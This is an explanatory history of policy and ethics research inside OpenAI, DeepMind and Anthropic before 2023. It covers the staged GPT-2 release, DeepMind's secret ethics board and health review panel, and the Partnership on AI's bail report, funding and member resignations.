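# Policy research teams inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic before 2023

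## What the labs' policy teams were

Policy research in the AI industry is the study of how AI should be developed, released and governed. Between about 2016 and the end of 2022, three companies developing the most capable systems employed people to do it: OpenAI in San Francisco, DeepMind in London and, from 2021, Anthropic, also in San Francisco. These researchers wrote about how criminals or propagandists might misuse a model, how much of a model a company should publish, how outsiders could check a company's safety claims, and what governments should measure. Each company stood to gain or lose from its researchers' conclusions.

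OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

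Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and from then on most of its money came from Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In 2023 Google merged it with another of its AI groups to form Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit public benefit corporation. Private investors funded it, and by 2022 much of the money had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

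### A few terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. GPT-2, the model that made OpenAI's policy team widely known, was trained only to predict the next word and had 1.5 billion parameters, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours explained on its podcast in March 2019. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Weights are the most numerous kind of parameter, but people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably, and "the weights" usually means the whole file of learned numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it with further training. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and in practice it means access to many expensive chips. An API, or application programming interface, lets users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

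Miles Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research, explained in SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022) why the choice between publishing a model's weights and offering an API matters a great deal for policy. A developer that publishes the weights can attach a licence forbidding certain uses, but it has no practical way to enforce it. With an API, it can monitor use and refuse requests. Brundage added that the cost of compute and the need for engineering skill had for a while confined large language models to a handful of labs, and that this lead was already shrinking.

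Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in its early years, used GPT-2 to explain why a lab should have policy staff. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict words, but its researchers later found that it would summarize an article if they typed "TL;DR:" at the end, and that it could translate a little between English and French. Clark argued to 80,000 Hours that if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, people working on safety and policy should be there while their colleagues test it. This is a good argument for access, but the arrangement also meant that policy researchers depended on their employer for that access, and that outsiders needed the company's permission to repeat the work before release.

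### OpenAI's policy team

Clark had been a journalist and had covered neural networks for Bloomberg. According to Entrepreneur, he left OpenAI in 2020 after more than four years, so he must have joined in about 2016. When he testified to Congress in April 2018, the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) listed him as OpenAI's "strategy and communications director", a job that included AI policy. By early 2019 he was policy director.

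Brundage joined OpenAI's policy team in 2018 as a research scientist. He came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity, and had earlier worked at the US Department of Energy. Amanda Askell, a philosopher with a doctorate from New York University, did a project for OpenAI and then took a research post there sometime between September 2018 and February 2019. Irene Solaiman was a researcher and public policy manager at OpenAI in 2019, according to Innovators Under 35, a list of young technologists, which credits her with leading the phased release of GPT-2.

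Gretchen Krueger joined OpenAI in about the middle of 2019. She had done policy research there for almost five years when she left in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out*. Her earlier employers include the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, and New York City's economic development agency, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile page, *Gretchen Krueger*. Cullen O'Keefe joined in August 2019, three months after graduating from Harvard Law School. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, advised the team from outside and gives her dates as senior policy adviser as 2018 to 2023.

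That comes to six staff and an adviser by the autumn of 2019, though there may have been others. Clark put the whole of OpenAI at "a hundred or 120 people" that February, so the policy team was a noticeable fraction of the organisation. The team grew with the company. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024) that he had managed "dozens of people" over six years.

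The team was an odd mixture of people by design. In a note that O'Keefe passed on to a job-seeker in January 2020, Clark wrote that he looked for candidates with an "idiosyncratic specialism". The specialisms at the time included the long-term ethics of AI, the geopolitics of compute, how generative models represent different groups of people, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Clark was as happy to hire someone with no degree and a record in industry as someone with a doctorate, but he insisted on technical familiarity because the team spent much of its time embedded in technical projects.

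The clearest description of what these people did all day comes from the same exchange, a question-and-answer session on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. O'Keefe (2020), in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, sorted the team's work into three kinds:

- internal advocacy, meaning efforts to get OpenAI to meet its own policy goals;
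- outward-facing research on questions in AI policy;
- advocacy, in public and in private, with governments, other companies and the like.

He had spent most of his own time on the first two. The research consisted of reading the literature, drafting and collecting comments. For the internal part, he went through areas of law that might govern a developer's dealings with rival developers, governments or consumers, looked for strange cases that advanced AI could create, and asked the engineers which were realistic.

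Clark had bigger ambitions for internal advocacy. In the 2019 interview he said the policy team was starting to build controls over OpenAI itself, which would extend to board decisions and limit what other teams could do. He saw this as a research project, and said that if a hundred or so colleagues could not agree to constraints on their own work, there would be little reason to think the whole world could. He also admitted that it took a lot of persuading, because policy arguments are mostly qualitative and the people he had to convince thought in numbers. This kind of work is the hardest to assess from outside, because its successes are internal decisions that often leave no written record.

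### Research, lobbying, press work and safety

"Policy" in a technology company usually means government relations. Brundage complained to 80,000 Hours in 2019 that a lot of people with "policy" in their job titles were briefing politicians, answering the public's questions and worrying about press coverage. Clark's complaint about lobbying was that companies usually put an ex-politician or lobbyist in the capital and an engineer at head office, and neither understood the other's work. He called himself a translator. He went to Washington every month and spent perhaps half his time talking to people, many of them officials, about where the technology might go in the next four or five years.

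This work differed only slightly from lobbying. Lobbyists work for a legislative result that their client wants, whereas Clark offered technical forecasts. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), he chose to address Congress on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. But he also wanted the team's research to line up with the bills that governments were considering, and he worked for a company that those bills might one day regulate.

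Clark described OpenAI as having separate branches for capabilities, safety and policy. Safety staff asked how to design a system that does not do harmful things, and how a user could know it was not deceiving them. Policy staff asked how institutions should handle such systems and who would hold OpenAI to its intentions. Askell half regretted the separate names. She borrowed a remark from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down" because not falling down is part of building a bridge.

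OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 combined all of these jobs. The company released a small version of the model and held back the largest one, citing the risk of misuse. The decision drew on some research into who might abuse a text generator and how. Policy staff worked next to the engineers, and Brundage used the model a lot in the few months beforehand and produced some of the sample texts in the announcement. Clark's team also did diplomacy, letting contacts in several governments try the model without revealing how it worked and asking how worried they were.

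Clark also described a press strategy, comparing OpenAI to a lawnmower manufacturer whose publicity leads with the news that the mower leaks a little oil. He reasoned that reporters felt the downsides of AI were undercovered, so OpenAI would give them a downside to write about and see whether public discussion improved. At the end of the same episode, Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours mentioned that some people suspected a publicity stunt, but her colleague Niel Bowerman thought sincere worry was a much more likely motive. The two motives seem compatible, since Clark had described both the strategy and its purpose. Later that year, *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described the staged release and the research with outside partners, and gave advice to other labs.

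By August 2022 OpenAI had a separate public policy team to talk to governments, so its policy researchers no longer had to do the lobbying themselves. Brundage told SuperDataScience that his team, Policy Research, was something like an "internal think tank" that studied the social effects of models through red teaming and work with outside researchers. He said the evidence it gathered went both to the people who set the rules for OpenAI's products and to those who dealt with officials.

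### Where the staff came from and where they went

The teams drew on a small pool of people. Brundage and O'Keefe came to OpenAI by way of the Future of Humanity Institute, where O'Keefe had been an intern in the summer of 2018, and both kept an affiliation there after they joined OpenAI. Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, went to DeepMind in 2021. Toby Shevlane, who had analysed the reaction to GPT-2 while at Oxford, joined DeepMind later. Rosie Campbell moved to OpenAI in mid-2021 from the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, charities and academics. She helped set up safety rules for OpenAI's API and afterwards joined Policy Research.

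Clark left and became one of Anthropic's founders, and Askell went to Anthropic too. Solaiman built AI policy at the property company Zillow and then moved to Hugging Face, according to FWD50's *Irene Solaiman*. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models whose weights anyone can download, whereas OpenAI was famous for holding a model back. O'Keefe spent four and a half years in policy and legal jobs at OpenAI before joining the Institute for Law & AI, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*. Brundage left in October 2024 for nonprofit work, partly to be more independent. Krueger now supports people who are resisting the race to build ever more powerful AI.

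These connections help explain why the teams' reports had so many outside authors. The best-known early example, a February 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, had 26 authors from several institutions, including Brundage and Clark. One reason was that a team of half a dozen people did not know enough to cover every subject the work involved. Askell said the job felt like trying to get a doctorate in seven subjects at once, from game theory to international relations. Clark would come back from Washington wanting to know who was the best person to ask about gene editing or the horsepox virus.

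The other reason was credibility. Clark imagined OpenAI devising a measure of a system's safety and taking it to the Partnership on AI, which then had about 80 members. If some of them agreed that the measure was sound, he could tell policymakers that OpenAI wasn't the only organization that thought so.

Brundage conceded that the 2018 report's recommendations were rather abstract, and said that with 26 authors and several institutions involved, they more or less had to be. Askell defended the abstraction, arguing that a specific rule such as "don't release your model" would do harm if the whole field adopted it. Brundage also came to think that the report had expected too much from other fields. He said a lab can learn only so much about its own model from a case study of influenza research.

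Some of the outsiders were close to the labs. Brundage was at Oxford when the malicious use report came out, and a reader could fairly have counted him as one of its independent academics, but he was working for OpenAI by the end of that year.

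## DeepMind's ethics board and ethics unit, 2014 to 2020

In January 2014, years before DeepMind had an ethics research team, its founders agreed to sell the company to Google only if Google promised to look into the ethics of the technology it was buying (Shead, 2016, Business Insider). Google set up an ethics board at their request. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what DeepMind was so worried about, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to prevent human extinction.

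Neither Google nor DeepMind would say who sat on the ethics board. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said in 2016 that he wanted to make the names public, according to Nature World News (2016), but he didn't. The date of the board's first meeting is also unclear. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) put it in early 2016, but TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) noted that the Guardian could not get DeepMind to confirm that the board had officially met at all. In October 2017, Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch was still asking DeepMind to publish the names or at least explain why it wouldn't.

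The journalist Hal Hodson gave the first account of the board's legal basis in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine *1843*. He wrote that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up, in the year before the sale. The agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so that Google could not take control of it unilaterally.

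Hodson's only source for the contract was an anonymous person familiar with the deal, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. If the account is right, the board existed to protect DeepMind from Google. It was a poor check on DeepMind itself, since all three founders were members, according to a second source. The board's purpose might also explain some of the secrecy, because a body that settles who controls a technology doesn't need the public's trust to do its job. The board's authority also covered AGI, which did not exist yet, and Hodson does not say who would decide that it had arrived.

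### The review panel for DeepMind Health

In 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with acute kidney injury. The app used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and no AI. The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build it. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, criticised the project for its lack of clarity and openness. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law.

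DeepMind announced its panel of outside reviewers before this ruling, in February 2016, together with its new health division. Some later reports wrongly presented the panel as a response to the ruling. The panel's nine unpaid members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, who had run digital services for the British government. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired it.

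The panel had an unusual amount of freedom. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements, could talk to the press whenever they liked, set their own agenda and had £50,000 a year to hire experts without DeepMind's approval (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Suleyman wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us", and admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

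The members of DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel commissioned their own legal opinion on the Royal Free data, and argued that a company so close to Google should meet a higher standard than others. In June 2018 the panel set out 12 principles, including that the company should not extract excessive profits from the public sector and should build systems that work with competitors' products (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it against the principles every year. The panel also wanted the company to be more open about its business model (Digital Health, *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'*).

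But the panel could not make DeepMind do anything. Bracken asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors. Several people familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed, and that Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Huppert replied that the panel was more radical than Bracken had expected because its members, unlike directors, had no duty of confidentiality. Huppert had a point, since directors usually have to object in private, but public criticism works only as long as the company cares about it.

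In November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said the promise still held because no contract would move without the hospital's consent, but it had given the hospitals only three days' notice of the change. It also said it would scrap the review panel, at least in its existing form. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the company thought the panel too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some members had already questioned their access to information, the force of their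 recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

On 3 October 2017, three months after the Royal Free ruling, DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. The company had been developing the unit for 18 months, according to *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (AI Business, 2017), so work on it began before the ruling. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit. Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was deputy prime minister and had then been a policy manager at DeepMind, where Legassick had been a policy adviser. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017), Legassick and Harding gave the unit two aims: to help technologists put ethics into practice, and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI.

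The unit started with eight full-time researchers and planned to have 25 staff within a year, as Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* reported. Six outside fellows were to advise it and criticise its plans. They included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and Christiana Figueres, a climate change expert. Science Trends summarised the five principles the unit adopted:

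- Social benefit: developers should build AI to serve societies and the environment around the world.
- Rigour and evidence: the unit would open its research to peer review and criticism.
- Transparency: it would name its partners and projects, give grants without restrictions, and not try to influence the results of studies it paid for.
- Diversity: it would draw on many disciplines and points of view.
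- Collaboration: it would support public as well as academic debate.

The transparency principle matters most for independence because it dealt with the unit's money and could be checked. Although the funder still chooses whom to pay, an outside academic with an unrestricted grant can publish an unwelcome finding without asking the funder, and readers who know about the grant can take it into account.

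The ethics board was secret and, if Hodson's sources were right, had legal control over a future technology. Ethics & Society published its work and named its advisers, but it had no announced power over any project. Suleyman explained at the unit's launch that the board dealt with AGI, which Quartz described as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. Quartz saw no indication that the new unit would examine DeepMind's own work. The health panel covered the NHS projects. The public arrangements therefore left out everything else DeepMind was doing, such as the speech system that Google began using that month for the voices of its Assistant.

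### What the unit produced

According to DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, the company paid for public discussions and citizens' juries on AI, run with the Royal Society (Britain's science academy) and the RSA (a social reform charity). It also gave unrestricted grants to several universities and helped found the Partnership on AI.

In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2018), Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac examined when a statistical difference between groups is unfair. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. It may be rejecting women because they are women, or women may be applying more often to departments that reject most applicants. Chiappa and Isaac proposed drawing a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences, then deciding which routes from sex to admission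 are unfair. The direct route is plainly unfair, but the fairness of the route through choice of department depends on why women choose as they do, which the admissions data don't show. They applied the same reasoning to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argued that a developer can't choose a sensible fairness test for a model before working out what kind of unfairness is in the data.

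Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher on DeepMind's staff, took on a broader problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want or ought to want, and Gabriel showed how much that phrase leaves open. A system might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or it might follow moral values. A system that obeys instructions to the letter can produce results nobody meant, and people's preferences can be harmful to themselves or others. Gabriel favoured principles that draw on several of these. He then argued that the hard part is not discovering the true morality but finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. He considered three ways to look for them:

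- seeking beliefs that different cultures already share, such as support for human rights;
- asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society;
- combining people's actual views by voting or something like it.

Gabriel also argued that the technical and moral questions can't be handed to separate teams, because the method used to train a system may limit which values it can take on.

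*Decolonial AI* (2020) was more openly political. Shakir Mohamed, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, wrote it with Isaac and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford. They started from the idea that colonial power relations outlast colonial rule, and looked for the same patterns in AI. For example, companies hire low-paid workers in poorer countries to label data, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. Mohamed, Png and Isaac wanted developers to use this history to anticipate the effects of AI, and to learn from the people their systems affect instead of only instructing them.

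Taken to its conclusion, Gabriel's argument counts against any company, including DeepMind, choosing the values of a powerful system by itself, so this work was not public relations. But none of the three papers assessed a decision DeepMind had made, so Quartz's doubt was fair on that point.

### The objection to working inside

*Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, a piece written for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics a few days after the launch, welcomed the unit as a source of knowledge but argued that, being internal to DeepMind, it would lack the independence needed to build public confidence. The Council, a British body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology, was not quite neutral, since an executive at the trade association techUK had just held it up as the model for a national AI body. Lomas objected that DeepMind was studying the ethics of a technology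 from which it meant to profit.

Legassick and Harding defended the unit by arguing that people who build a technology must answer for its effects, and that the unit would combine outside voices with technical insight from DeepMind's own researchers. DeepMind's year-end review, *2017* (2017), called for new forums for discussing AI's effects "both within and outside AI companies". Suleyman expected critics to ask whether this was "just in-housing" and said he shared the usual concerns.

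Nuffield and DeepMind were partly talking about different jobs. Working inside a company gives a researcher the early access that Clark wanted for OpenAI's policy staff, but it doesn't qualify the researcher to reassure the public that the company has behaved well. Nuffield's criticism was about reassuring the public, and DeepMind didn't really answer it.

### From a unit to a review process

DeepMind's later accounts describe its ethicists as taking part in the company's ordinary decisions. By 2022 an Institutional Review Committee was meeting every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations, according to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). Ethicists sat on it in rotation with engineers, safety researchers, security experts and policy staff. The old unit's name survived for a while in job titles. An undated DeepMind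 advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, sought someone to analyse the risks and benefits of projects and make recommendations, mainly to DeepMind's own teams. Research for publication also continued, most visibly on the harms of language models. By 2024 there was also an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg, according to a Google DeepMind presentation (2024).

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the committee's best-documented case. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts on matters including biosecurity and human rights. It had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to publish them with clear labels. They also judged that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm, and many argued for free access. The committee endorsed a wide release.

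The advice changed the product, which the fellows and the published papers had no obvious way to do. But it was an easy case, because DeepMind wanted to publish and the experts agreed. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that reviewers regularly suggest changing or slowing down research, but gave no example.

### The talks with Google

DeepMind's leaders spent part of these years trying to loosen Google's hold on the company as a whole. Their financial position was weak. By Hodson's figures, in 2017 DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Hodson thought the leaders' main leverage was the loyalty of the researchers, many of whom felt closer to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, than to Google. The same researchers complained to Hodson about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper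 to a journal or conference. DeepMind's own managers imposed these controls because they feared alarming the public about AGI, so more independence from Google would not necessarily have given researchers more freedom.

The negotiations ended in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised the Wall Street Journal's report that Alphabet had called off the talks after DeepMind proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Hodson's source had said in 2019 that the original agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Either the source overstated that protection, or the agreement covered only a future AGI and left Google in charge of everything DeepMind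 made before then.

Hassabis ran the merged Google DeepMind until 2026, when he stepped aside to concentrate on science, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (August 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had co-written the account of AlphaFold's release, said then that his primary focus was delivering the plans for Gemini, Google's flagship AI model.

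## The Partnership on AI and its member companies, 2016 to 2022

While DeepMind was running its own ethics bodies, it also helped to start one with its competitors. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, usually called the Partnership on AI. The nonprofit would recommend good practice and help the public understand the technology. Companies, campaign groups, charities and academics share its membership and governance.

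Suleyman became a founding co-chair of the Partnership. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), he hoped for "new models of open collaboration and accountability" around AI. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016), Parloff thought the companies were also trying to calm public fears. The founders said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

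### Who sat on the board

The founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and five for academics and nonprofits. In January 2017 Apple joined as a sixth founding company, and the board grew to twelve. The six "independent" members, whose names were reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, an economics institute, an association of AI researchers, and OpenAI.

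OpenAI's place on that list looks odd now. It was still wholly a nonprofit, so it met the formal test, but it was also building AI in the same field as DeepMind and Facebook. Its representative was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. According to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, he appears in the Partnership's tax filing for 2017 but not in the one for 2018, so he left the board before OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. OpenAI returned to the board in October 2023, when Brittany Smith, its head of UK policy and partnerships, took a seat.

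According to the Partnership on AI, its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, and Google and DeepMind share one seat that rotates between them. DeepMind had a second link to the board in the early years through Verity Harding of Ethics & Society, who was the Partnership's treasurer.

The Partnership on AI's membership grew much faster than its board. In May 2017 the Partnership announced 22 new partners, 14 of them nonprofits. The new partners included Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of 2019 the Partnership had more than 100 partners in 13 countries.

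### Money, agenda and obligations

The six founding companies initially funded the Partnership with multi-year grants. Companies that joined later contributed annually, and foundations also gave money. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that the 23 for-profit members each paid in the low to middle six figures, which is very little for companies of their size.

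According to ProPublica, the Partnership took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent $3.8 million. From 2019 to 2023 it spent more than it received every year, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. Part of this pattern is probably due to accounting, since American nonprofits usually record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Still, the early money gave the staff a reserve, though a shrinking one, in case any one company withdrew.

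The Partnership had rules to keep donors from influencing its findings. It treated companies' main contributions as general support, so that a company could not pay for a particular conclusion. Some corporate money still went to specific subjects. DeepMind paid for a fellowship on diversity in the AI industry, which Demis Hassabis announced at the Partnership's 2019 meeting in London, and the Partnership promised to publish the results, according to its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020).

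Staff oversaw the choice of projects, looking for timely topics on which the partners had something particular to offer. The board approved the overall strategy but had no say over the conclusions of individual projects. Neither companies such as Amazon and Google nor nonprofits such as the ACLU could therefore use their board seats to vote down a report.

Members did not have to act on what the Partnership published. Its general tenets included a commitment to open research on the ethics of AI, but it announced no penalty for companies that ignored them.

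### How the bail report came to be written

The best-documented example of the process is a report on software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In 2018 California passed S.B. 10, a bill that would have abolished cash bail and made courts rely more on these predictions. That November the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement for the state's Judicial Council, which had to decide how to deal with bias in the software.

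Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, a member organisation, described the dispute over the draft in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. They thought better data would not help, because arrest records reflect where the police have been looking as well as who has committed crimes. They also pointed out that the Partnership had promised not to lobby but was trying to influence legislation. The staff responded by adding that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a score alone, without a hearing.

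The critics weren't satisfied and urged the lab's director, Joi Ito, to leave the Partnership. Ito complained privately that "they water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed in. Ochigame was not a neutral observer, having volunteered with a group that wants to abolish prisons. But the account quotes emails from the time showing that other members had the same worry.

Partnership on AI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019. According to the report, the staff wrote it with a working group on fairness, transparency and accountability, and took suggestions or whole passages from 30 to 40 partner organisations. It set out ten requirements for using such tools and concluded that existing ones failed to meet most of them. The experts the staff consulted were nearly unanimous that courts shouldn't use current tools to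 detain anyone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether any future tool could be good enough, and the staff recorded the disagreement without resolving it.

The report was tougher than Ochigame's account of the draft suggests. A legislature can ask whether the software is fairer than a judge, or whether it is better than other reforms that would cost less or threaten fewer rights. The staff reported that the people they consulted widely preferred the second question, and they told legislatures to ask it whenever they could, which might well lead a legislature to buy no software.

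However, the staff stated that the report did not represent the views of any particular member, and they did not name the contributing organisations. Companies therefore did not have to defend the report, and outsiders could not use it to criticise them for breaking their word.

Ochigame also noticed that none of the big companies sold bail software, so the report did not threaten their business. Amazon and Microsoft were selling facial recognition, and on that subject the Partnership published an educational guide but took no position. It did take a position on visas, asking governments to make it easier for AI researchers to move between countries, which would help any company that hires them. All three cases are consistent with members' interests deciding where the Partnership took a stand, but three cases are too few to prove it.

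### Documentation and deepfakes

ABOUT ML, which began in 2019, was closer to the companies' daily work. It aimed to establish what developers should document about a machine learning system, such as where its data came from, how well it performs, how it was tested and what maintenance it needs. A steering committee of about 30 people from partner organisations revised the guidance in response to public comments. The Partnership also worked with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab to consult people developers rarely ask, and added a glossary as a result. ABOUT ML produced a long reference document and a shorter guide with questions for each stage of a project.

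In a submission to the US government about the difficulty of disclosure, the Partnership on AI (2021) explained that contributors wanted to change the list of information for outside readers, partly because organisations were willing to share only so much. Contributors also saw a need for documentation that companies would use to hold themselves accountable internally. Such records are useful to a company's own engineers, and a regulator might later demand them, but they don't let outsiders check the company's claims. The Partnership also called for a public discussion of what outsiders would need to know, a question it had by then been working on for two years.

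The Partnership's other prominent project was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that detects manipulated video. Facebook and Microsoft took part, and a Partnership committee of researchers, media organisations and campaigners helped shape it. Neither company had to give up a product, and Facebook, which hosts enormous amounts of video, had its own reasons to want a good detector.

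The Partnership published other guidance too, including six recommendations in 2021 on how to publish risky AI research.

### Baidu and Access Now leave

The search company Baidu, the only Chinese member, joined in October 2018 and left in 2020. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). But Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Wired that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. Politics therefore seems a likelier reason for leaving than the membership fee.

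Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its staff wrote in Access Now's *Artificial intelligence* that it had joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". Its resignation letter gave three main reasons for leaving: civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking; the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitude or got them to consult campaign groups regularly; and members' views were so far apart that the resulting publications were of little use to an organisation that wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance. Access Now accepted that the Partnership could not adopt that position.

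Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said members were already making small changes, and gave the deepfake competition as an example. She also believed the work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

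Lyons may have been right about the private influence, but nobody outside could check it. The clearest change in members' behaviour that year was prompted from outside the Partnership. In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police forces. VentureBeat did not report Lyons claiming credit for that. An organisation that worked by agreement could hardly deliver what Access Now was asking for while two of its founders sold facial recognition.

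### What a body without enforcement can do

The Partnership could bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and pay staff to turn their arguments into something a legislator could use. The bail report is good evidence of that. The Partnership could also do the tedious work of agreeing on a documentation format, which no company has much reason to do for its rivals.

The Partnership on AI had much less to offer when good behaviour could hurt a company commercially. Its page about publication norms gave the example of a developer that delays a release to work on safeguards, only for a competitor to use the delay to launch a similar system without them. The Partnership proposed to coordinate discussion of such cases. Discussion might help if each company was willing to wait as long as the other did, but the Partnership could not make the competitor wait.

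The Partnership could have embarrassed its members even though it was voluntary, but it mostly gave up this power by rarely revealing who had contributed to its papers. Anonymity probably made companies more candid in meetings, but it also let them get credit for belonging without having to answer for what they did. The only sanction available to a dissatisfied member was to leave, and this worked unequally. The Partnership lost an annual payment when a company left, but only some of its reputation when a campaign group did.

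### The Partnership since 2022

The Partnership has since become more willing to name companies. Eighteen organisations that support its later guidance on synthetic media (images, audio and video made or altered by AI) have submitted case studies of their practice, with Google among the last to do so, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The companies describe their own conduct, so the studies are not audits, but readers can compare a named company's account with what it does. Other recent work covers the effect of AI on workers, the use of AI inside large companies, and how model developers document the effects of their systems after release.

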